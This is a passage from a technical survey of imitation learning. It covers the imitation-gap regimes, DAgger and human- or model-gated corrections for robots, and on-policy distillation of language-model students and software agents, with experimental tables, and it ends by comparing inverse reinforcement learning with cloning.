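Assuming plentiful data, Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes based on two conditions, whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach. They measure the second condition with C, the largest ratio in any state of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's.

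| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Cloning: falls to 0 with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, so C is finite | Cloning: the smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Cloning: T²ε. Interactive labels: uTε |

Suppose a car spends 10% of its time on the verge when the learner drives and 1% when the expert drives. If no other state has a higher ratio, C is 10. With T = 1,000, u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the gap for cloning is at most 50, compared with 1,000 from the quadratic bound.

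In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace further expert labels. The trainer runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how many times as often the learner visits each state as the expert did, and weights each recording by that ratio. Each recording from the verge would count ten times. If the estimated ratios are accurate, the bound becomes uTε, or 5 in the example. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong to this regime, but they do not measure how many.

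Standard benchmarks mostly belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, cloned policies averaged a reward of 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487, and 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496. Because the learner and the expert have the same information in these benchmarks, good results on them do not show that cloning works when the expert has information the learner lacks.

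Hidden information rules out the easy regime and limits what interactive labels can achieve. These labels can remove a factor of T from the bound, but they cannot reduce ε below the error caused by averaging, which is 0.5 for the two doors.

### Copying an expert that sees the full state

Robotics researchers often create a better-informed expert on purpose. In *expert distillation*, they train an expert in a simulator with access to the exact state, then train a second policy to imitate it from camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) compares this approach with reinforcement learning directly from images.

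The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk and a humanoid walk. The expert learned by reinforcement learning from the full state. The learner usually received the last three images and trained by cloning or DAgger, with squared loss. The images gave the learner less information than the expert had. A network trained to predict the state from them recovered joint angles well but made large errors on the angular velocities of the limbs.

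With deterministic dynamics, cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid. DAgger performed best on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert.

Song and colleagues then varied T from 50 to 450, with five runs at each length. They divided the gap by T, so a flat line would mean that the total gap grows in proportion to T, and a steady upward slope would mean that it grows with T². The slope was steep for cloning and shallower for DAgger.

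Foster and colleagues found little dependence on T in similar tasks, but their learners could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that an unsuitable policy class may be a more fundamental source of growth with T than a shortage of data. This fits the theory, since the guarantee without a quadratic penalty assumes realizability. But the evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing experiments in two papers. A cleaner test would be to train some learners on images and others on the full state of the same task, and vary the number of demonstrations for each.

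### When reinforcement learning does better

Randomness in the environment favours reinforcement learning. In the theoretical model of Song and colleagues, each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and can be misleading otherwise. If the dynamics are deterministic, a learner that has identified the state once can work out later states from its own actions, so an occasional bad image does little harm. With the total cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that an interactive learner using the last L observations and actions has a gap of at most

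O(δ) + 2T · √|S| · (8δ)^(L/2),

where O(δ) is a constant times δ. For δ = 0.01, 100 states and T = 100, the second term is about 0.007 with ten observations. With three it is about 45, which is useless as a bound on a cost that cannot exceed 1.

If the dynamics are random, old observations become less useful. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at random at every step, so only the current image helps the learner identify the state. With δ = 0.01, the learner can misread at least one state in about 63% of 100-step runs, however many past images it receives.

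Reinforcement learning can look for the action with the lowest expected cost given what the learner knows, even if the expert would choose differently. For example, a car in fog should slow down, but an expert that can see through the fog has no reason to, so the learner doesn't learn to slow down from the expert's labels.

The experiments are consistent with this account. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements, reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Longer image histories sometimes helped reinforcement learning, while slowing its training, but did not help DAgger.

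Changing the expert can also help. For a test environment with a noise level of 0.2, the best expert to imitate was one trained with a higher noise level. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the test environment had no noise. This is probably because noise in training favours an expert that acts similarly in similar states, so confusing two states matters less.

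Reinforcement learning requires a reward, however, which these experiments had but human demonstrations alone do not supply.

### An expert who never has to look

Suppose the room with the two doors also has a window, and the learner can look through it to see where the prize is before opening a door.

| Policy | Agreement with the expert's first action | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|
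| Open a door at random | 50% | 50% |
| Look first, then open the right door | 0% | 100% |

The expert already knows which door hides the prize, so it never looks. Any training that rewards agreement with the expert's first action will choose the worse policy, which opens a door without looking. DAgger does not fix this, because the expert still labels the start of the run "left" or "right", never "look". If the learner happened to look, the expert's later labels would train it to open the door with the prize, but they would not train it to look in the first place.

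Robots face the same problem when their view is narrow. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a grid world in which the expert sees all eight neighbouring cells and the learner sees only the three in front of it. The expert's fastest route requires no turning, but the learner has to turn often to avoid hitting obstacles. The expert would have to change its behaviour before the learner could usefully copy it.

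Interactive labels can still teach some kinds of search. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) let the learner try and fail, then train it to predict the expert's behaviour given the record of those failures. In an example with three doors, the learner gets repeated attempts. Once it has found door A empty, it sees the expert go only to B or C, so it stops trying A. If B is empty too, it goes to C. It needs two attempts on average, compared with three for a learner that guesses afresh each time.

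The method achieved about twice the reward of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration across 11 environments, and needed up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. The learner explores by trying actions that the expert would take if the hidden facts were different. This excludes looking through the window, which the expert would never do, wherever the prize was. The method therefore suits tasks where a wrong attempt does little harm and is informative, such as searching a house for an object.

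Another solution is to infer the expert's objective. The demonstrations show that the expert wants the prize, and a planner that accounts for the learner's ignorance could work out that the learner should look first. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for looking, so somebody has to supply that as a prior assumption.

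### Imitating only where the learner can

If a reward is available, training can combine it with imitation. Weihs and colleagues train a second network purely by imitation to check how well the learner's observations predict the expert's action. The main policy imitates the expert where the prediction is good and learns from the reward where it is poor.

In a harder version of the door problem, one door needs a code and gives a reward of 1. Another door gives 2 and the rest give −2, but only the expert knows which one gives 2. With four doors in total, a learner that copies the expert chooses at random among the three doors without a code, for an average of −0.67. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the reward for failing to enter the code. The combined method scored 1, the best possible without the expert's knowledge.

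In on-policy self-distillation, a student language model attempts a maths problem, and a teacher, which is a copy of the same model with the reference solution in its input, scores each token. Hossain and colleagues cut the student's attempts short and let each model finish them. The teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time on attempts that had originally failed, compared with 37% for the student, and 99% of the time on attempts that had succeeded, compared with 95%. Most of the teacher's advantage therefore came from information the student would not have when deployed, and the advantage was concentrated in the failed attempts, which made up about 70% of the training data.

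Training only on attempts with a correct final answer raised the largest model's (8 billion parameters) gain on competition problems from 0.14 to about 3.2 percentage points. Hidden information may not explain all of this improvement. In the smaller models, most attempts hit the length limit before reaching any answer, so selecting correct attempts also replaced unfinished solutions with finished ones.

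## Are expert corrections worth their cost?

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches, and it needs thousands of these labels. A planning program can provide them in a video game. For a robot, the expert is usually a person, whose time is expensive and whose labels may be wrong. For a language model, the expert is usually a larger model. It can label any amount of text, but researchers disagree about how useful its feedback is on text that a weaker model wrote. The same effort could often go into recording more demonstrations, so corrections are worth collecting only if they teach the learner more than those demonstrations would.

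### Labelling without control

People steer by watching how the car responds. If the car drifts right and needs a 5-degree correction to the left, a driver in control turns the wheel 5 degrees, sees the drift stop and straightens up. In DAgger, the learner may be in control while the expert's wheel is disconnected. The car keeps drifting, so the expert turns the wheel further, to 10 or 20 degrees, and the learner trains on labels that overcorrect. Liu and colleagues warned about this loss of feedback. Labelling recordings afterwards removes the time pressure but does not restore the feedback, and labelling is also awkward for a robot arm, where each label is a precise movement of several joints.

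HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person real control. Kelly and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The learner acts until the person sees a problem, takes over, brings the robot back to a good state and returns control. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, used this method to train a two-armed robot to fold clothes. In the notation used here, the policy in control is

π_exec(s) = g · π*(s) + (1 − g) · π(s),

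where g is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Only the states with g = 1, and the person's actions in them, enter the dataset. The formula resembles DAgger's mixture of expert and learner, but DAgger draws the controller at random with a probability set in advance. Here g depends on what the person sees.

### What gating gives up

DAgger's guarantee relies on labels for a representative sample of the states the learner visits. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and a person takes over at step 701 for 50 steps. DAgger would collect 1,000 labels. HG-DAgger would collect 50, and only the first would be for a state the learner reached without help. The other 49 are useful for showing how a recovery continues, but they are for states the person's actions led to.

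When a person chooses when to correct the robot, a low loss on the corrections does not imply a low loss on the states the learner reaches on its own. The online-learning argument still applies, but only to the states in the dataset, which depend on the person's choices. The dataset leaves out errors that the person tolerates or overlooks. It also leaves out the worst states, because the person intervenes before the robot reaches them, and nobody will do that after deployment.

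The dataset also lacks the states that the learner handles well, so training on corrections alone could damage behaviour that already works. Developers usually compensate by mixing in other data. One method described below draws 30% of its training sample from the original demonstrations, and another draws half of every batch from the robot's own successful runs.

Human gating also requires someone to watch the robot all the time. One person can do this for one robot, but not for a large fleet.

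### Automatic takeovers

In robot-gated methods, a program decides when to call the person. ThriftyDAgger (2021) trains several copies of the policy and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a state is new. It also trains a model to estimate the risk of failure, and calls the person if the state looks either new or risky. Both signals depend on the task, and the first also depends on the policy, so they may need retraining or recalibration as the policy improves.

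Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a signal that does not depend on the policy. A pretrained model called Robometer watches the video, reads the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The method calls the person in either of two cases:

- **Lost progress.** Over the last 75 estimates, progress falls almost steadily, and the latest estimate is at least 0.05 below the highest. This happens when an object slips from the gripper.
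- **No progress.** Over the last 225 estimates, there is no upward trend. This happens when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

Trends are measured by the rank correlation between the estimates and time, which is +1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. The thresholds are −0.9 for the short window and 0 for the long one. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so the short window also needs the minimum drop of 0.05. Otherwise, a drop from 0.60 to 0.59 could look like a failure.

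Li and colleagues chose these settings in simulation and used them unchanged on a real robot arm. When the method triggered a handover, a person took over by remote control and finished the run. The table shows how often the robot succeeded alone before training and after two rounds of corrections. Diff-DAgger, another automatic method, hands control to a person when a diffusion policy's training loss is high for the action the policy proposes.

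| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Remove two objects from a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a single run changes it by 5 points, and most differences between the methods could be due to chance. The average gains are more informative. Reward-DAgger gained 15 points on average, ThriftyDAgger about 4 and Diff-DAgger about 6. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, especially in early rounds.

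The paper also measures the return on human effort, which it defines as

(success rate of robot and person together) / (1 + share of runs in which the person intervenes).

A robot that always calls the person and always succeeds scores 0.5, the same as one that never calls and succeeds half the time. The score doesn't account for how long each takeover lasts, and on the real robot a run counts as a success if the person *could* still have recovered when the method called. The score is therefore a rough guide to how well a method chooses when to call, and doesn't measure the person's labour.

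Robometer's estimates can reveal a failure only after it has begun. Calling the expert after progress is lost may be soon enough for a dropped marker, but it would be too late for a car at the edge of a cliff.

### An equal number of trajectories

None of these results shows whether the same number of ordinary demonstrations would have helped as much. *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a simulated humanoid robot. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the exact positions of objects. The learner had only the robot's own camera, its body sensors and a written instruction.

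Training started with 200 successful demonstrations. Each round then added 200 corrections, collected as follows:

1. Run the learner and save the simulator's state at every step.
2. If the run fails, pick one of the saved states at random.
3. Restore that state and let the expert continue from there.
4. Keep the expert's part of the run if it completes the task, and discard it otherwise.

This differs from DAgger, which would label every state in the run. The control group received no corrections, only 800 successful demonstrations from the expert, to match the number of trajectories the learner had after three rounds. The table gives success rates over 100 runs.

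| Training data | Pick up an object | Open a drawer | Press a button | Walk, then pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| One round of corrections | 17% | 55% | 58% | 1% |
| Two rounds | 30% | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| Three rounds | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |
| 800 demonstrations | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations made almost no difference on any task. Corrections raised success rates on the two picking tasks from zero, and a difference of 54 points is too large to plausibly be chance. The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. The 6-point difference on the drawer task could be chance with 100 runs, and the 12-point difference on the button task is borderline.

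Corrections helped most with picking, perhaps because grasping leaves little room for error. A hand that is slightly out of place misses the object, and demonstrations that always succeed contain few examples of what to do after a miss. Drawer handles and buttons may allow more error. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The comparison uses equal numbers of trajectories, but the effort of collecting them differs. Corrections begin partway through a run, so they probably contain fewer steps than full demonstrations, which makes the result more impressive. But collecting them required extra runs by the learner and failed attempts by the expert. It also required restoring the exact moment before a failure, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real kitchen.

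### Corrections on real robots

In *TILDE*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on real robot arms. They started with 100 or 200 human demonstrations per task and added 30 episodes of one kind: further human demonstrations, takeovers by a person, or takeovers by a pretrained robot model. The pretrained model had the same architecture as the learner but had learned from a broad collection of robot data before training on the same demonstrations. A progress monitor triggered its takeovers. The table gives scores out of 100 after training by plain cloning, with credit for partial success.

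| Data | Fold a dishcloth | Put pens in a cup | Put a drink in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20.8 | 37.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 more demonstrations | 27.8 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| 30 takeovers by a person | 34.7 | 75.9 | 60.0 |
| 30 takeovers by the pretrained model | 48.6 | 63.0 | 50.0 |

Human takeovers helped more than additional human demonstrations on all three tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that human corrections are worth more than the same number of human demonstrations. The advantage was about 30 points for the pens, 16 for the drink and only 7 for the dishcloth, on which each policy had 12 trials. Lu and colleagues do not report how long an ordinary demonstration took, so the table does not show which gives more improvement per hour.

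For the dishcloth, collecting one usable episode took 96 seconds when a person took over and 49 seconds when the pretrained model did, including failed attempts. Thirty episodes took about 48 minutes with a person and 24 with the model. Most of the saving came after the takeover, when the person needed 54 seconds on average to finish the task by remote control and the model needed 22. The model recovered slightly less often than the person on two of the tasks. When the student also learned from the pretrained model's predicted actions, both kinds of takeover gave similar results, with 65.3 and 63.9 on the dishcloth and 80.6 each on the pens.

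Automatic takeovers therefore save a lot of human time if a capable model already exists for the task. A person still has to demonstrate tasks that no model can yet do.

### When to take over

An early takeover is more likely to succeed, but it may teach the learner less. Lu and colleagues varied when the takeover happened in simulation and trained on the same amount of data each time.

| Moment of takeover | Teacher completes the task | Student's success after training |
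|---|---|---|
| 50 steps before the monitor's signal | 78% | 75.8% |
| At the signal | 55% | 80.8% |
| 50 steps after the signal | 43% | 76.2% |
| No takeovers | – | 71.8% |

When the teacher takes over fifty steps before the signal, the robot is often still close to the states in the demonstrations, so the teacher's actions add little. Takeovers fifty steps after the signal are more likely to come too late for the teacher to recover. The share of takeovers that succeed is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are, because a teacher who steps in at the first sign of trouble may recover many times but improve the policy little.

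### When demonstrations do as well

Corrections do not always outperform demonstrations. In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the robot model π0.5 to 12 simulated tasks with 50 additional runs per task. In the methods that used corrections, an expert could intervene in those runs. Full retraining on 50 demonstrations raised the average success rate from 53% to 71%. Two standard ways of learning from corrections, adjusting a small set of additional weights and learning a correction to add to the model's actions, reached only 68% and 64%.

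Their own method used the same kind of corrections and reached 78%. π0.5 is a flow policy, so it turns random noise into an action in small steps. FlowDAgger leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to choose the noise. The expert supplies an action, however, so the method has to work out which noise would have produced it. Each forward step has the form

x_{k+1} = x_k + Δ · v(x_k),

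where v is the direction the model predicts and Δ is the size of the step. To reverse it, the program needs the x_k that satisfies this equation. It starts by guessing x_{k+1}, puts the guess into v, computes a better guess and repeats this five times. Ten such reversals lead from the expert's action back to the noise.

The same corrections thus gave better or worse results than demonstrations, depending on how the policy learned from them. The test also favours demonstrations by comparing equal numbers of runs, because the expert controls every step of a demonstration but only part of a corrected run.

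Retraining on demonstrations also made the model worse at other tasks. After retraining on 50 demonstrations of hammering, its average success on five unrelated tasks fell from 96% to 2%. FlowDAgger kept it at 88% because it leaves the original model unchanged. Using corrections doesn't explain the result, since adjusting a few of the model's weights with the same kind of corrections cut average success to 30%.

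Murray and colleagues tested FlowDAgger on eight real-robot tasks, with 5 to 20 additional episodes each. It did better than retraining on demonstrations in six tasks, equally well in one and slightly worse in one. The largest improvement was in packing a toolbox, where 10 episodes raised the success rate from 13% to 80%. FlowDAgger can only select actions that the original model can produce, so it cannot teach an entirely new movement.

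Some projects combine corrections with reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. FlowDAgger compares them separately in simulation. Its method and a rival both chose the noise for an unchanged model, but the rival learned by trial and error from a success signal instead of from corrections. After 50 runs per task, the rival had raised average success only from 53% to 55%, compared with 78% for corrections. Trial and error might catch up with many more runs.

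The effect of corrections is also hard to isolate in large robot projects. DeMaVLA folded clothes successfully in 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for a π0 model that Su and colleagues retrained on folding data. But DeMaVLA also had a different architecture and 5,000 hours of pre-training on other robot data. With only 500 hours of pre-training, it folded shirts successfully in 55% of trials instead of 100%. The paper reports no version without corrections, so how much of the gain came from them is unknown.

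### A language model as the expert

When a language model writes text, each token is an action. For an *agent*, a language model that uses tools over many turns, it is more natural to treat a whole turn as one action. The state then includes both the text so far and the tools' results. An early mistake, such as editing the wrong file, affects everything the agent sees later.

In *on-policy distillation*, a *student* model writes text and a larger *teacher* model, acting as the expert, scores every token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, because the teacher gives feedback on text that the student produced. But the two methods differ in who acts, what the teacher supplies and how training measures disagreement.

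| Method | Who acts during training | What the teacher supplies | Usual measure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (cloning) | Teacher | Its own complete text | Forward divergence |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A probability for each of the student's tokens | Reverse divergence |
| DAgger | Teacher and student, in changing proportions | Its own next action in every state | Forward divergence |

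Both measures are Kullback–Leibler divergences. The forward version averages over the teacher's probabilities, and training on the teacher's sampled text minimises it. The reverse version averages over the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives two good next tokens, A and B, 49.95% each and a bad one, C, 0.1%.

| Student | A | B | C | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
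| Commits to one good token | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Covers both, with errors | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The forward divergence favours the student that covers both good tokens, even though it picks the bad one a fifth of the time, while the reverse divergence favours the one that commits to A. One argument for the reverse version is that a small student may be unable to reproduce everything the teacher does, so avoiding bad tokens can matter more than covering all the good ones.

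The reverse version also has a weakness. In a common form, the teacher scores only the token the student generated. If the teacher gives that token a low probability, training makes it less likely, but the score does not identify a better one. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the student gives one wrong token 98%, another wrong token 1.9% and the right token 0.1%. Penalising the first token raises the second token's raw score 19 times as much as the right token's. A DAgger label would identify the right token directly.

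DAgger also works when only the teacher's text is available, while this form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which some companies do not provide for their models.

### DAgger for software agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained student agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix real software bugs, using a teacher with 30 billion. They applied DAgger turn by turn. The teacher labelled every turn but controlled a shrinking share of them. Each update used only the latest batch, whereas the original DAgger trains on one growing dataset.

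The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with automatic tests. The researchers could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
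| DAgger, with turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These small students score far below the state of the art, and even some 32-billion-parameter models in the same comparison reached 34% to 37%. The differences between training methods matter more here. DAgger raised the share of tasks solved by 3.9 percentage points over on-policy distillation with the smaller student and by 3.6 with the larger, or about 17 or 18 more tasks. Either difference alone could be chance, but a similar gain at both sizes makes that less likely.

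Most of the smaller student's improvement came from supervised fine-tuning to imitate the teacher, which more than doubled its score. DAgger added another 4.4 points. Whether those points are worth the cost depends on the teacher's price, because the teacher has to label every turn of every practice run.

Li and colleagues also measured drift directly by letting the 4-billion-parameter student generate text alone and calculating its reverse divergence from the teacher on that text. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The rise is consistent with distribution shift, since the student kept fitting the teacher's text while moving away from the teacher on its own text.

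Mixing in the teacher's actions helped most at the start. After about 3,000 training samples, DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. A weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and much of the teacher's feedback then concerns attempts that have already failed. Ross and colleagues gave the same reason for leaving the expert some control in Super Mario Bros.

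### Is the teacher lost on the student's text?

Researchers agree that on-policy distillation can go wrong but disagree about why. One explanation is that the student's mistakes lead to text the teacher would never write, and the teacher's feedback on such text is unreliable. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on mathematics problems. At several points in training, the teacher completed two partial solutions to the same problem, one begun by the student and one by the teacher. A separate model graded the results.

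The two completions grew less alike as training went on. By the end, the one that began with the student's text scored clearly lower on about 24% of problems. If the teacher fails to penalise a bad pattern in the student's text, the student may produce more of it in the next round and receive feedback that is no better.

Their remedy is to generate the training text from a blend of the two models, with token probabilities in proportion to

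π(a | s)^(1−η) · π*(a | s)^η,

where η runs from 0 for the student alone to 1 for the teacher alone. Suppose the student gives a bad token 60% and the teacher gives it 1%. A good token gets 10% from the student and 80% from the teacher, and a third token gets the remaining 30% and 19%. With η = 0.5, the bad token's probability falls to 13%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each token would leave it at 30.5%, so the blend is much better at avoiding text that the teacher finds implausible. To save computing time, a third model learns to imitate the blend.

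Averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 28.5% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 35.4%, and its answers became 41% shorter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 17.5%.

Zhao and Yu (2026) argue in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* that the teacher can cope with the student's mistakes but scores them badly. They picked out the turns where an untrained student differed most from the teacher, and had the teacher take over eight times from each. The table compares the results with how often each model succeeds from the start of a task, for a 4-billion-parameter student and a 9-billion-parameter teacher.

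| Environment | Student, from the start | Teacher, from the start | Student, from these turns | Teacher, from these turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 43.4% | 63.1% | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 33.7% | 33.5% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 28.0% | 32.0% | 18.6% | 27.5% |

Starting from these turns, the teacher still did better than the student, but only by 4 to 9 points. In the household tasks, its lead was 4 points, compared with about 20 from the start of the task, which suggests that the student's mistakes hampered the teacher there. In the other two environments, its lead was larger from these turns than from the start. These comparisons are approximate because the figures from the start come from different tasks.

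These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a teacher can do worse when it starts from the student's text than from its own and still do better than the student. The dispute is about which problem does more damage.

Zhao and Yu blame the scoring, because a teacher that judges one token at a time does not see how the attempt ends. In a household task, checking one more cupboard is reasonable at almost any moment, so the teacher scores it well each time, even though an agent that keeps checking runs out of turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give that attempt no reward, but on-policy distillation does not penalise the failure.

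To test this, they showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers and had it score the student's text again. The teacher's probabilities for words that express hesitation or searching fell two to three times as much as those for the rest of the student's reasoning. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these revised scores without seeing the takeover, and used the copy for ordinary on-policy distillation.

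| Environment | Original teacher | Teacher trained to copy its takeovers | Teacher with revised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65.8% | 76.8% | 81.9% |
| Online shopping | 34.6% | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| Science experiments | 34.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The figures are the student's success rates. Students taught by the teacher with revised scores also ran out of turns about half as often, mainly because they spent fewer turns searching. This supports the idea that the teacher's original scores had encouraged delay. But about half to two-thirds of the gain also appeared when the teacher simply trained on its own successful takeovers, so part of the improvement may come from the teacher being better at these tasks.

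The mathematics results show a similar sign of delay. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, answers averaged about 16,300 tokens, close to the apparent maximum of 16,384. Those students may also have learned to continue without finishing. If so, the blended text could have helped partly because the teacher's influence led the students to finish their answers.

Lu and colleagues' robot experiments also suggest that a student benefits from watching the teacher act as well as from its advice. They placed the robot in 12 situations in which something had gone wrong with the dishcloth. A student that had learned the teacher's suggested actions for states it had reached itself recovered from 5 of them, no more than a student that had learned suggested actions only for states in the demonstrations. A student that had also learned from complete recoveries by the teacher managed 8, and the teacher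 itself managed 9. A single suggested action shows how a recovery begins, but not the states that follow. Twelve trials are too few to be conclusive, but all three students learned from the same teacher's suggested actions, so a difference between teachers cannot explain the result.

However, complete takeovers require a lot of computation. Zhao and Yu ran 19,200 of them in each environment before the student's training began. In the household and science tasks, the training itself used only 2,400 attempts by the student. The rival methods did not receive this extra computation, so the comparison does not show how much they would have gained from it.

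## Does an inferred objective carry over better than a copied policy?

Textbooks and surveys often say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises better than cloning. Gammelli and colleagues call it a "more generalizable alternative", and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* attributes its advantage to modelling the expert's reward instead of only mimicking actions. This could mean either that an inferred objective needs fewer demonstrations to do well in the environment where the expert acted, or that it keeps working after that environment changes.

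### The number of demonstrations

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* supports the claim with the quadratic bound for cloning. But Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid this penalty, so a fair comparison needs rates for both approaches under similar conditions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a rate for inference. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of d known features and fit the weights to N demonstrations with a maximum entropy model. If the dynamics are deterministic and some set of weights reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is of order

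d/N.

Earlier error bounds for inverse methods shrank only as 1/√N and grew with T². But cloning also has a d/N rate when the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithms of its action probabilities are weighted sums of d features, plus a constant that depends only on the state.

The rates match because the calculations are closely related. With deterministic dynamics, maximum entropy inference and cloning with log loss both maximise the probability of the recorded runs, but inference searches only the policies that are optimal, in the maximum entropy sense, for some set of weights. Inference therefore needs fewer demonstrations if this restricted set is simpler than the set cloning would search and still contains the expert's policy.

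The Pittsburgh taxi drivers are a plausible case, because 22 weights described their preferences. With 2,200 trips, the ratio of parameters to trips, d/N, would be 0.01. For a cloned policy with a separate parameter for each of the 900,000 road transitions, d/N would be about 400, although the squared distance cannot exceed 2. This comparison overstates the advantage of inferring an objective, because a well-designed network could do much better than a policy with one parameter per transition.

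Cloning can also have the advantage. Suppose a driver follows the tram line out of habit, and the reward features don't include where the trams run. "Turn where the tram turns" is a simple rule to clone, but no weights on distance, road type and turns would produce it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend inference when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy is simple but no reward in the chosen class explains it.

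They find that inferring the objective has a further advantage when the true cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features, because matching the expert's average features, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, is then enough to match the expert's cost. The error bound shrinks only as 1/√N, but it still holds for continuous actions, where cloning errors can grow exponentially with T. Much of this advantage comes from knowing the dynamics, which the cloning methods in that comparison do not use.

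When the dynamics are random, luck in the recorded runs changes the average features, which can raise the error of feature matching above d/N. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood could probably avoid this extra error, but the training problem is then no longer convex in general. These results are all theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave practical tests to future work.

### Is judging easier than producing?

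Another argument for inferring an objective is that judging behaviour may be easier to learn than producing it. Much of the evidence comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model, which is the policy, to give answers that score well. This usually works better than training the policy directly on the same choices.

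Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why, given that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data. They prove that, under ideal conditions, both procedures give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions.

One of their theorems concerns demonstrations. It covers a version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer the expert's text to its own. The update is the same as in cloning, plus a term that averages the slope of the log-probability over the model's own texts x. That average is always zero:

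Σ_x π(x) · ∇log π(x) = Σ_x ∇π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The last two steps hold because the probabilities add up to 1 for any model weights. So on average, comparing the expert's text with the model's own adds nothing to cloning in this version of the method.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation–verification gap*, which exists when checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as in sudoku. If a simple reward model explains people's choices, it is easier to learn than a complex policy, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. As in the taxi example, the benefit comes from searching a smaller set of policies.

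However, their models learned to write summaries from preference data (people's choices between two candidates), not from demonstrations. Preference data include summaries labelled as worse, whereas demonstrations show only what the expert did. The experiments therefore do not show that judging is easier to learn than producing when the data are demonstrations.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, when experts solve a task in different ways, the gap from imitating them shrinks as 1/√N, while the error of a learned judge shrinks as T/N. This comparison has a similar limitation, because the judge learns from reward labels, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

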